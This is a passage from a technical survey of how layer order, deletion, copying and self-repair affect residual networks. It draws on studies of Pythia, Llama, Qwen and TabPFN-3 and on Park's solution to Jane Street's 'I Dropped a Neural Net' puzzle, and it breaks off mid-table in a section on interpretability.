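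Deleting a layer can become more harmful during training because the layer's update grows or because the rest of the model becomes more sensitive to losing it. To separate these causes, Tao and colleagues studied six training runs of Pythia-160M. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the share of top predictions changed by a deletion rose from 29.0% to 36.9%. The missing update also grew, from 39% to 59% of the size of the stream. When the researchers scaled the missing updates to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the average effect on the output was slightly smaller at the later one, though it was larger for the smallest disturbances they tried. So growing updates are a likely reason that deletion does more harm later in these runs, but the researchers don't claim to have measured how much each cause contributes.

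The same growth could help explain why replacement distances diverge from interchange distances in the larger Pythia models. To a first approximation, the error from copying one layer over another is the difference between their updates, and that difference grows if both updates grow in proportion. Comparing the two distances with update sizes at the same checkpoints would test this.

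## Recovering the original order of shuffled layers

A network that tolerates a new layer order, meaning that the change does little damage, may still have a preferred order. It has no preferred order only if every order gives the same output. In the earlier example, layers that added 0.1x and 0.05x² gave 1.1605 in one order and 1.1550 in the other. The difference is small, but anyone who knew that the intact output was 1.1605 could tell which layer came first. Layers that added 0.1x and 0.3x gave 1.43 either way, so their order can't be recovered from the output. In 2026, one group of experiments reconstructed the lost order of a small residual network, and another measured what a tabular model loses when its order changes.

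### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street, a trading firm, took a trained network apart and invited the public to reassemble it. The network has 48 residual blocks, each of which computes

x + V·relu(Ux + u) + v.

The input matrix U turns the 48 numbers of the residual stream into 96 hidden values, and the output matrix V turns these into an update of 48 numbers. The vectors u and v are biases. After the last block, a final layer reduces the stream to one prediction. The firm supplied the 97 pieces without labels, the code for a block, and 10,000 rows of data. Each row contains 48 inputs, the original network's prediction and the true value. The firm's puzzle page, *I Dropped a Neural Net*, lists over 100 solvers.

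The shape of each piece shows whether it is an input matrix, an output matrix or the final layer. That leaves 48! ways to pair the matrices and 48! ways to order the resulting blocks, or about 10¹²² arrangements. Hyunwoo Park published a full solution in February 2026 under the puzzle's title, *I Dropped a Neural Net*.

### Pairing the matrices

Each block has its own numbering of hidden neurons, so an input matrix fits only the output matrix from the same block. To find the pairs, Park multiplied every output matrix V by every input matrix U. The product VU has 48 rows and 48 columns, and its diagonal shows roughly how each number in the stream affects its own update. Renumbering a block's hidden neurons doesn't change this product, because the reordering of U cancels the reordering of V.

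For true pairs, the diagonal entries tend to be negative. Each candidate pair therefore gets the score

|sum of the diagonal entries| / √(sum of all squared entries).

The 48 true pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and none of the 2,256 false pairs scored above 0.58, so picking the highest-scoring partner for each matrix recovered every block.

If the two matrices were unrelated, positive and negative diagonal entries would mostly cancel, and a typical score would be 1/√48, or 0.14. The highest possible score is √48, or 6.9, for a block whose product is a multiple of the identity matrix. The true pairs score well below this maximum because a uniform diagonal accounts for only 6% to 22% of the sum of squared entries in their products. Most of what these blocks compute is therefore in the rest of the product.

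Other traces of joint training also identify the pairs. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes a score that measures how well the hidden directions U produces most strongly match the ones V responds to most strongly. This score was much noisier. The true partner ranked first for only 4 of the 48 matrices, and its median rank was 12th. Even so, an algorithm that maximised the total score while using each matrix once found all 48 pairs.

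### Why stable training leaves a negative diagonal

Deep networks train more reliably if signals stay roughly the same size as they pass through the layers. Park assumes an idealised form of this condition, in which each block preserves the squared size of small changes, on average over inputs.

Suppose a block has a one-dimensional input, and its update has a slope of 0.2 for half of the inputs and −0.2 for the other half. With the skip connection, the block multiplies a small change in the input by 1.2 or 0.8, and the square of the change by 1.44 or 0.64. These last two factors average 1.04, so the squared change grows on average. For that average to be 1, the slopes must be slightly negative on average.

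The general argument has the same form. Let J be the Jacobian of the block's update, so that the whole block has the Jacobian I + J. The condition is

E[(I + J)ᵀ(I + J)] = I.

Multiply this out and add up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace (tr):

2·E[tr J] = −E[‖J‖²],

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The relu step lets a signal through only where a hidden neuron is active. If each neuron is active for half of the inputs, the average of tr J is half the trace of VU, and therefore

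tr(VU) = −E[‖J‖²].

The right-hand side is negative for any block whose update responds to its input. In the puzzle network, the traces ranged from −13.5 to −7.4.

The proof explains the sign of the diagonal but not the wide gap between true and false scores, which depends on how large the rest of the product is. Park first noticed the pattern in a separate network with the same design, trained on the same data. This is some evidence that the pattern comes from training and not from a peculiarity of the firm's model.

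### From a rough order to the exact one

To get a rough order, Park fed the raw inputs to each block separately and sorted the blocks by the average size of their updates, from smallest to largest. This relies on updates tending to grow with depth. The reassembled network's predictions differed from the original's by a mean squared error of 0.0368.

Park then went through the 47 neighbouring pairs of blocks, swapping each pair and keeping the swap if the error fell. The error reached zero after 13 sweeps through the pairs, with 122 swaps kept.

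Two other starting orders also led to the solution. One sorted the blocks by the size of their output matrices (the square root of the sum of squared weights), which requires no data. For the other, Park swapped each of the 1,128 possible pairs of blocks in the first rough order, one pair at a time, and recorded how the error changed. Park then combined these comparisons into one order using a Bradley–Terry model, which ranks competitors from paired contests.

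| Starting order | Error at start | Error after one sweep | Sweeps with swaps | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of update | 0.0368 | 0.0217 | 13 | 122 |
| Size of output matrix | 0.0759 | 0.0059 | 6 | 72 |
| Paired comparisons | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 5 | 37 |

The number of swaps limits how wrong each starting order can have been. Swapping two neighbours changes the relative order of only one pair, so an order that needed 122 swaps had at most 122 of its 1,128 pairs reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of at least 0.78. Sorting by the output matrix gave a tau of at least 0.87, so the sizes of the weights alone reveal most of the original order.

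Park does not explain why the order with the larger initial error needed fewer swaps. That order may have had fewer reversed pairs but a few that added especially large errors, since the first sweep removed 92% of its error.

### How large an error of 0.0368 is

A mean squared error can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the outputs. Park mentions only in a caption that the features and outputs are normalised, and doesn't say how. If the outputs have a variance of 1, as they do after the most common kind of normalisation, the rough order's error is 3.7% of the variance, and a typical prediction is off by about 0.19 standard deviations.

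Just before the final swap, when only one neighbouring pair was still in the wrong order, the error was 0.000052 in two of the searches and 0.000223 in the third. On the same assumption about scale, typical predictions were off by 0.7% and 1.5% of a standard deviation, respectively. Someone using the network would hardly notice errors this small, but comparing its predictions with the original ones still identifies the correct order.

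The puzzle shows that this network works fairly well with up to about a tenth of its pairs reversed. Park did not measure the error of a random order, so we can't tell from the puzzle how the network would perform after a complete shuffle.

### Why near-commuting blocks make the search smooth

If two neighbouring blocks nearly commute, swapping them changes the output only slightly. An order with a few mistakes then has a small error, and more mistakes usually mean a larger one, so the search can improve the network one swap at a time. If every wrong order gave useless predictions, as often happens in networks without skip connections, the error would not show whether an order was almost right. The search would also fail if the blocks commuted exactly, because every order would have the same error.

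Small swap errors still don't guarantee success, because two mistakes can cancel. Suppose one reversed pair shifts a prediction by +0.3 and another shifts it by −0.2, for a combined error of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. Correcting only the first pair raises the squared error to 0.04, and correcting only the second raises it to 0.09, so a search on this prediction alone would stop at the wrong order. Suppose the same two mistakes shift the prediction for a second data point by +0.3 and +0.2. The mean squared error over both points is then 0.13, and correcting the first pair lowers it to 0.04. With 10,000 data points, two mistakes are unlikely to cancel on most of them.

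The solvers' experience suggests that a good starting point matters. In a blog post also titled *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Arkved sorted the blocks by output matrix, swapped neighbours until the error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and expected the same method to fail from a random start. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* reports that a search following gradients through blends of different orders got stuck. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck, succeeded in 13,000 steps from a starting point based on weight sizes.

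### What the inconsistent triples mean

The paired comparisons were sometimes inconsistent. For example, they might put block X before Y and Y before Z, but Z before X, which no single order can satisfy. Park reports 66 such violations among 17,296 triples, or 0.38%. But these are 22 different triples, each counted three times, so the share of inconsistent triples is 0.13%. If every comparison were a coin toss, a quarter of the triples would be inconsistent.

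The network could still have a definite order despite the inconsistencies. These involved blocks less than 15 positions apart and tiny changes in error, with a median of 0.00018 compared with 0.041 for all comparisons. Park also made the comparisons on 2,000 data points while many other blocks were still out of place, and swapping two distant blocks moves both past everything in between. These conditions could easily reverse the measured preference between blocks that nearly commute.

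Once the pairs were known, the search needed the original predictions, because the weights alone gave only an approximate order. Unlike the method for restoring the order of permuted neurons, it did not need a copy of the original weights. The complete reconstruction was of one small network, trained on data that Park suspects may be synthetic.

### Reordering a model that reads tables

The layers of a tabular foundation model depend much more on their order. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one such model, whose classification version has 53 million parameters. Given a table in which some rows have known labels, such as patients with a diagnosis, the model predicts the labels of the remaining rows without changing its weights. Prior Labs trained it entirely on synthetic tables.

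The model works in three stages. The first processes each column, and the second condenses each row into a vector of 512 numbers. In the third, 24 transformer layers pass information among the labelled rows and from them to each unlabelled row. A final step compares each unlabelled row with all the labelled rows and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

*When Does Depth Help?* reports what happens when only the 24 layers of the third stage change order, on 60 classification datasets:

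| Order of the 24 layers | Average accuracy | Compression | Datasets on which the learned order was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.806 | 1.94 | – |
| Shuffled | 0.650 | 1.05 | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 0.682 | 1.01 | 56 of 60 |

To measure compression, the researchers counted how many directions they needed at each layer to account for 90% of the variation among the unlabelled rows' vectors. If three directions account for 60%, 35% and 5% of the variation, the count is two. Compression is the highest count at any layer divided by the count at the last layer. In the learned order, the count rises through the early layers, stays high and then drops sharply near the end. A ratio close to 1 means that this final drop has almost disappeared. Both kinds of reordering lowered the ratio on all 60 datasets and brought the average close to 1.

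The missing contraction probably explains little of the lost accuracy. On 72 datasets, the researchers also applied the model's final step to the vectors at earlier depths. Accuracy was 85.6% after 20 layers, before most of the contraction, and 87.4% after all 24. The contraction therefore accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, while reordering the layers lowered it by 12 to 16.

The same measurements suggest that running layers in the wrong order can be worse than skipping them. After only the first three layers, accuracy was 80.4%, 7 points below the full model. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different sets of datasets and stopping early leaves the important first layers in place. A fairer test would keep those layers fixed and compare skipping the rest with shuffling them.

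### Why reversal might do less harm than shuffling

Reversing the layers reduced TabPFN-3's accuracy less than shuffling them did, the opposite of the result in Llama2-7B. The simplest possible explanation is chance. *When Does Depth Help?* does not report how many random orders the shuffled score is based on, and a few unusually damaging ones could account for the 3-point difference. For Llama, Sun and colleagues averaged over ten random orders.

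The tests also differed in which layers moved. Sun and colleagues left the first and last layers of Llama in place, whereas all 24 layers of TabPFN-3's third stage could move. When every layer can move, the damage may depend mainly on where a few sensitive layers end up.

Reversal also keeps all 23 pairs of neighbouring layers together, compared with about two in a typical random order, and it keeps the middle layers near the middle. In TabPFN-3, the vectors change least between layers 9 and 17 (counting from 0). After a reversal, these nine layers still run one after another, in positions 6 to 14. That could help if they work as a group, although the reversed middle layers of Llama also kept their neighbours and still did worse than shuffled ones. Testing many random orders, with and without the end layers fixed, would help separate these explanations.

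### Swaps in other tabular models

Like TabPFN-3, some other tabular models are sensitive to the order of their layers. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six of them, using 49 two-class datasets. Skipping a middle or late layer usually did little or no harm, but the models were generally sensitive to swaps, more so than language models. The older TabPFN-v2 was especially sensitive.

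In GPT-2 and Pythia, by contrast, swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Balef and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity may arise because layers have specialised to work with the particular layers around them, or because a swap disturbs two layers at once and so is harder to recover from. The second reason can't fully explain the sensitivity, since a swap also disturbs two layers in a language model.

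They also trained a small tabular model that runs a single layer six times, so it has no preferred layer order. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, and both clearly beat a model that ran one layer once. At this scale, the task seems to require repeated processing but not a particular sequence of different layers. The repeated-layer and six-layer models were both less accurate than TabPFN-2.5, a full-sized model.

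A model trained with different layers can't simply switch to repeating a single layer afterwards. *When Does Depth Help?* replaced TabPFN-3's 24 layers with repeated runs of one of them, and average accuracy on ten datasets fell by 8.8 percentage points. Three datasets accounted for 85% of the loss, including a vehicle classification dataset on which accuracy fell by 31 points. On a diabetes dataset, the repeated layer did slightly better than the original sequence.

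## Why reordering does little: averaging, refinement, composition and self-repair

Swapping two middle layers often does little harm, but the swap results don't show why. The layers might make similar contributions that add up in any order, they might take small steps along one path, or later layers might repair the damage. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) studies this question by measuring how the layers of language models change the residual stream and how the loss falls as models gain layers.

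### Three ways to use depth

Liu and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those computed before it, for example moving from grammar to meaning to reasoning.
- In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and a deeper network divides the path into smaller steps.
- In ensemble averaging, many layers attempt the same transformation, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the stream adds them up.

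The smooth path and averaging are versions of the refinement and ensemble readings of the 2016 image networks.

The regimes also differ in how much damage each intervention should do. Take an idealised 30-layer network in which every layer's update and its sensitivity to its input are both about 1/30. Deleting a layer omits one update, so the error is about 1/30. Swapping two layers causes an error of about 1/900, because both terms of that error are an update multiplied by a sensitivity. On a smooth path, neighbouring layers also differ by only about 1/30 of their size. Copying one over the other then causes an error of about 1/900, and the two terms of the swap error almost cancel, leaving about 1/27,000.

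| Change | Composition | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | Severe if one needs the other's result | 1/27,000 | 1/900 |
| Delete a layer | Severe if later layers need its result | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| Copy a neighbour over a layer | Severe if later layers need the lost result | 1/900 | 1/30 |
| Train with more layers | New kinds of computation | Smaller steps, loss due to depth falls as 1/depth³ | Smaller updates, loss due to depth falls as 1/depth |

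The last row gives Liu and colleagues' predictions. The other rows follow from the swap-error formula and are only orders of magnitude.

### How far each layer turns the stream

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia models and measured the angle between each token's vector before and after every layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vectors by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned them by around 26 degrees.

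For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made roughly even changes to the token's vector. For the other 0.4%, the vector almost stopped turning early on. If each layer handled a higher level of abstraction than the one before, simple inputs should finish early and difficult ones should keep changing. But the early-stopping tokens that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no context to process, rather than easy words in general.

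In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer also turned the vectors by a smaller angle on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. A deeper model that kept the early stages of a shallower one and added new stages after them would not show this pattern. Results were broadly similar for the Qwen2.5 and OPT model families, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the vectors by a large angle on average.

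Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers are not in the compositional regime. The angles are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure how far a layer turns a vector, not what the layer computes. A layer that combined two earlier results into a new one could turn the vector by the same 26 degrees as a layer that refined an existing estimate.

To distinguish a smooth path from averaging, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers. On a smooth path, these updates should point in nearly the same direction, but in the language models they were only weakly correlated, which favours averaging. The team did not consider this decisive without a network of known type for comparison.

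### How loss falls with depth

The two regimes also predict different rates of improvement. Liu and colleagues assumed that width, depth and data each contribute a separate term to a language model's loss:

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀.

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. They fitted the formula to 203 results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, leaving out the 40 with the highest loss. The fit gave a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 means doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to depth. The estimate is close to the 1 predicted by averaging and six standard errors below the 3 predicted by a well-trained smooth path. When they counted only ℓ − 2 layers, because the first and last behave differently, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

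The fit is good, with an average error of 0.4%, but it doesn't isolate depth as cleanly as the formula suggests, because the deeper Chinchilla models were also wider. Depth grew roughly as width to the power 0.67. With the fitted exponents, the depth term shrinks about as width to the power −0.8 and the width term as width to the power −0.98, which makes the two terms hard to tell apart.

To check stability, Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data and got an average depth exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Resampled fits normally centre on the original estimate, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the original 1.2 ± 0.3.

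### Small networks that learn from a known process

Liu and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce a known process. A 128-layer residual network, the teacher, turned random inputs into probabilities over 128 options, and students with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. The teacher and students had the same width, so the students' remaining errors had to come from their smaller depth or from training.

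One kind of teacher used the same weights in every layer, so its vectors followed a smooth path. The other had independent random weights in every layer, so its vectors moved more like a random walk.

The expected exponents come from adding up errors. If each of ℓ layers approximates the whole transformation and contributes an independent error of about 1/ℓ, the combined error is √ℓ · 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ. A student on a smooth path makes a smaller error at each step, about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they combine to 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

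The students matched both predictions. The exponent was close to 1 with independent teacher layers and approached 3 by the end of training with a smooth teacher. Giving the students two internal steps per block, a more accurate way to follow a smooth path, raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the independent layers.

These experiments show that residual networks can learn to average and that averaging produces the 1/depth pattern. They don't show that language models do the same, because a smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1 early in the student's training, when training was incomplete. The exponent stayed near 1 much longer when the teacher's probabilities were concentrated on a few options. Liu and colleagues set incomplete training aside as an explanation because they are interested in depth after training has converged. But next-token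 probabilities are often concentrated too, and the Chinchilla models' loss was still falling with more data, so incomplete training remains a possible cause of the Chinchilla exponent.

The toy networks also weaken the evidence from neighbouring updates. Even the students of smooth teachers had updates that were far from parallel, so weak correlation doesn't rule out a smooth process. The students were only 32 numbers wide and had no attention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same measurements.

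They also allow for a limited form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. To illustrate, they gave Pythia-12B a sentence placing the Space Needle in downtown Seattle, and added noise to the landmark's name so that the model could no longer predict the city. They then restored one token's vector at one depth at a time. Restoring the name helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring "downtown" helped in a later group. The recovery varied from layer to layer within each group, which they interpreted as a sign of noisy, redundant computation. But a restored vector contains everything written up to that depth, so the test doesn't isolate one layer's contribution. The example comes from only one model because the five smaller ones they tried rarely predicted Seattle even without the noise.

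### Why averaging does not make layers interchangeable

Replacing the middle layers of Llama 2 with copies of one layer did more harm than any other treatment tested. This is compatible with the finding that most layers make similar contributions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose each of ten layers should add 1 to a total but instead adds 1 plus an error of typical size s. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by √10 · s, or about 3.2s. Ten copies of one layer all make the same error, so the total is typically off by 10s. The average contribution is 1 in both cases, but the squared error is ten times as large with copies.

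Swapping any of these layers leaves the total unchanged. Overwriting one layer with a copy of another raises the error only from 3.2s to 3.5s, while deleting a layer leaves the total 1 too small. Measured by expected squared error, a copy does less harm than a deletion only if s is below about 0.58. So the layers can have the same average effect even when a copy does more harm than a deletion, as Garcia's measurements suggest for Qwen3-8B.

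The illustration leaves out how each layer responds to a changed stream. In Llama 2, repeated updates from one layer also pushed the stream outside its usual range, which could ruin the model even if the layers were not averaging anything. The failure of copied layers is therefore compatible with averaging but not evidence for it.

The assumption of independent errors also looks doubtful. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layer updates across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Updates from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. If the layers were averaging with independent errors, the cosine similarity would be positive, because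 the updates would share a target.

Opposed errors cancel better than independent ones. If the errors of neighbouring layers had a correlation of −0.2 and the rest were unrelated, the total error in the ten-layer illustration would fall from 3.2s to about 2.5s. (This calculation extends the illustration and is not one that Patrawala and colleagues make.)

The opposition also depends on what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers doubled a layer's update in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In the directions where the previous layer had written most, the next layer often removed the whole contribution, while in others it added about half as much again. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this interpretation. The pattern is absent from untrained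 models, and in OLMo 7B it first appeared between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

Such strong responses conflict with the idealised network above, where every sensitivity was about 1/30, and may explain why real swaps do more harm than the averaging estimate suggests. If KL divergence grows with the square of the error, that estimate puts the swap distance at about 1/900 of the replacement distance. Garcia found that the swap distance in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 30% of the replacement distance.

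### Do models combine intermediate results?

Order should matter most where one layer uses a result that another has just computed. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for such dependence by running Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time, and measuring how much the updates of all later layers changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them only slightly. The late layers were still about as important for the prediction as the early ones, so they apparently contribute to it without relying much on one another.

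In another test, the researchers skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few near the end. The second-half layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token rather than compute results that later tokens can use. The logit lens supports this interpretation, since the predictions it decodes from intermediate layers started moving towards the final one at about the middle of the model.

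The swap-error formula implies that, with such weak dependence, swaps in the second half should be mild even between layers that do different things. Garcia's mildest swaps in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were both in the second half.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a model uses more of its depth on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. In a simple arithmetic example, they erased one token's information at each depth. All the numbers, including those needed only for a later step, remained important until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in successive layers, it should have needed the numbers for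 later steps for longer.

They then compared two separately trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the deeper Qwen2.5-14B, by training linear maps to predict the deeper model's vectors from the shallower model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

This evidence against composition has limits. Many of the measurements used ten problems, and the depth scores used 20 examples per level. A difficult problem may need no more computation per token than an easy one, because a model can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Even a good linear match could miss a few features that only the larger model computes.

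The same paper gives evidence that transformers can learn to use depth differently. When the researchers trained 244-million-parameter models on mathematics from scratch, later calculation steps did use deeper layers. The effect was larger in models that reuse the same layers and in models trained to predict only the answers. Fine-tuning Llama on mathematics mostly failed to produce it. A residual architecture therefore doesn't prevent composition, and the usual training on general text may be part of why Llama shows so little.

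Later work has extended these findings without settling the cause. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models use about the same fraction of their depth as smaller ones. Neither harder tasks nor training Qwen2.5 models to produce long chains of reasoning significantly increased that fraction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found more variation between individual tokens. When a factual answer was several tokens long, the first token needed more depth than the rest. Gupta and colleagues say that models guess and then refine, with early layers tending to predict common words until the context is available. A model can therefore settle some tokens in earlier layers than others, even if its average use of depth hardly changes with difficulty.

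### Self-repair after damage

A layer that matters may seem unimportant in a deletion test if later layers compensate for its loss. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model using 1,209 factual prompts.

"The Hydra Effect" first measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred token. It then replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, and measured all the direct effects again. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of layer 20. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads.

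Some late feed-forward steps also changed. They normally lower the preferred token's logit, but lowered it less after the damage. Together, the two kinds of change restored about 70% of the lost logit when the middle layers were damaged. The model was trained without dropout or skipped layers, so self-repair doesn't require removing parts during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the difference between the expected and the actual change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit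 was higher after the head was removed than before.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 5 and the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head would leave 4.50, but scaling up the rest by 2% raises this to 4.59, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of the effect, but warn against treating this figure as precise.

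Individual neurons can also contribute to self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last feed-forward step made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair to iterative refinement. If several heads can perform the same task, the output of the first to do so may keep later heads from repeating it. If that head is missing, a later one performs the task instead. In support, they found that for some heads, adding the head's own output to its input reduces its contribution. But they also report that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements, so refinement may account for only some of a model's computation.

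### Compensation and prior redundancy

A model can survive damage because other parts were already supplying the function, or because they change their contribution after the damage. The second possibility includes both a backup that becomes active and a component that stops opposing the lost signal. Suppose components A and B both affect the score of the correct answer, and an experimenter removes A:

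| Relationship | A and B before | Total before | B after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Released opposition | 1 and −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented. When A is removed under redundancy, the answer may stay correct because B's contribution is enough, but the score falls by everything A supplied. With a backup, the score falls by only 0.2 because B takes over most of A's function. With released opposition, it falls by only 0.3, although B never supplies the missing function. Holding B at its usual output while removing A shows whether B compensates. The score then falls by 1 in the backup and released-opposition cases, while the drop in the redundant case is the same as before.

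In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-repair is released opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons' signal from its usual value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons.

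They describe the response of a later component with a straight line:

contribution = own effect + γλ.

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. If a component's own effect is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 after reversal. The component already opposes the signal in the intact model, and this opposition weakens as the signal does. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after serious damage would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

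Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. This is good evidence that these components respond continuously to the signal, but it comes from only one task. The researchers also chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so they may have missed other kinds of backup. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

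Compensation for a missing block may depend on more than the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from an image model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the blocks compute, and finds that the compensation depends on the content of the missing block.

### Repair in larger models

Self-repair can also become less effective as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) damaged attention heads in six Pythia models during a simple name-finding task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Some heads find her name and raise its logit, while others partly suppress it.

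After losing the same 0.5 logits from the name-finding heads, Pythia-410M recovered completely and slightly exceeded its original score, while Pythia-12B still had a loss of about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from suppression that was present before the damage. In the intact models, suppressing heads subtracted 1.1 logits at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B, so the larger model could recover less by reducing suppression.

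Backup heads still helped the largest model. In a separate test that removed about 0.85 logits, the remaining loss was 0.58 logits when the other heads could respond and 0.88 when the researchers held selected backup heads at their usual outputs. Storing the name-finding heads' weights at lower precision produced a similar trend. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

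These results make it unlikely that released suppression is the main reason models tolerate layer swaps. If it were, larger models would probably tolerate swaps less well, but Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust. The comparison is indirect, because Gupta and colleagues damaged selected heads and tested one task, while Lad and colleagues disturbed whole layers and tested on general text.

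A more direct test would combine the two methods by swapping two layers, holding the outputs of all later layers at their usual values, and comparing the damage with that of an ordinary swap. If holding the outputs fixed made the damage worse, the later layers must have been compensating. If the damage stayed small, the two layers' own updates must have changed little in the directions that affect the output.

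## What the experiments imply for modularity and for interpretability

Concluding from the harmless swaps that a trained network spreads its information over many layers requires four further assumptions: that a small average change is small for every input and task, that layers with similar representations do similar work, that layers are redundant if they can be swapped, and that a function has no definite location if it still works after being moved. If information were spread this way, there would be little point in looking for the part that performs a given function, as much interpretability research does.

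### From harmless swaps to spread-out information

An average can hide large changes on a few inputs. Garcia tested 100 prompts on GPT-2-Medium after overwriting one of layers 4 and 6 with a copy of the other. The average KL divergence was 0.042, but on one prompt it reached 1.00. The tokens that the intact model expects typically keep 96% of their probability at a divergence of 0.042, but only 37% at 1.00. A single prompt at 1.00 adds only 0.01 to an average over 100 prompts. Ranking pairs of layers by their worst prompt gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the average (a correlation above 0.92), so the average is a good guide to which pairs are safest, but it doesn't show how bad the worst case is.

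Rearranging a network can also hurt its performance mainly on one kind of task. For example, running pairs of layers in parallel hardly changed Qwen3-4B's general knowledge score but greatly lowered its mathematics score.

Layers with similar representations don't necessarily perform similar computations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores two layers as similar if they place the same inputs close together. When Garcia used CKA to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 9.6% after one deletion and 24.3% after three, more than after random deletions. Neighbouring layers can score as similar just because they share most of the residual stream.

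Swapping two layers can't show that either is redundant, because both still run. Even for the pair in Qwen3-8B whose swap caused the least divergence, copying one layer over the other caused about six times as much as swapping them.

A single layer can perform a function that still works after the layer is moved. Suppose a ten-layer network has to copy a number x into an empty position of the residual stream. In one version, layer 4 does all the copying and the other nine layers work on unrelated positions. In the other, every layer adds 0.1x. Both versions still copy x correctly if the layers are reordered.

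| Change | Result if layer 4 does the job | Result if ten layers share it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in any order | x | x |
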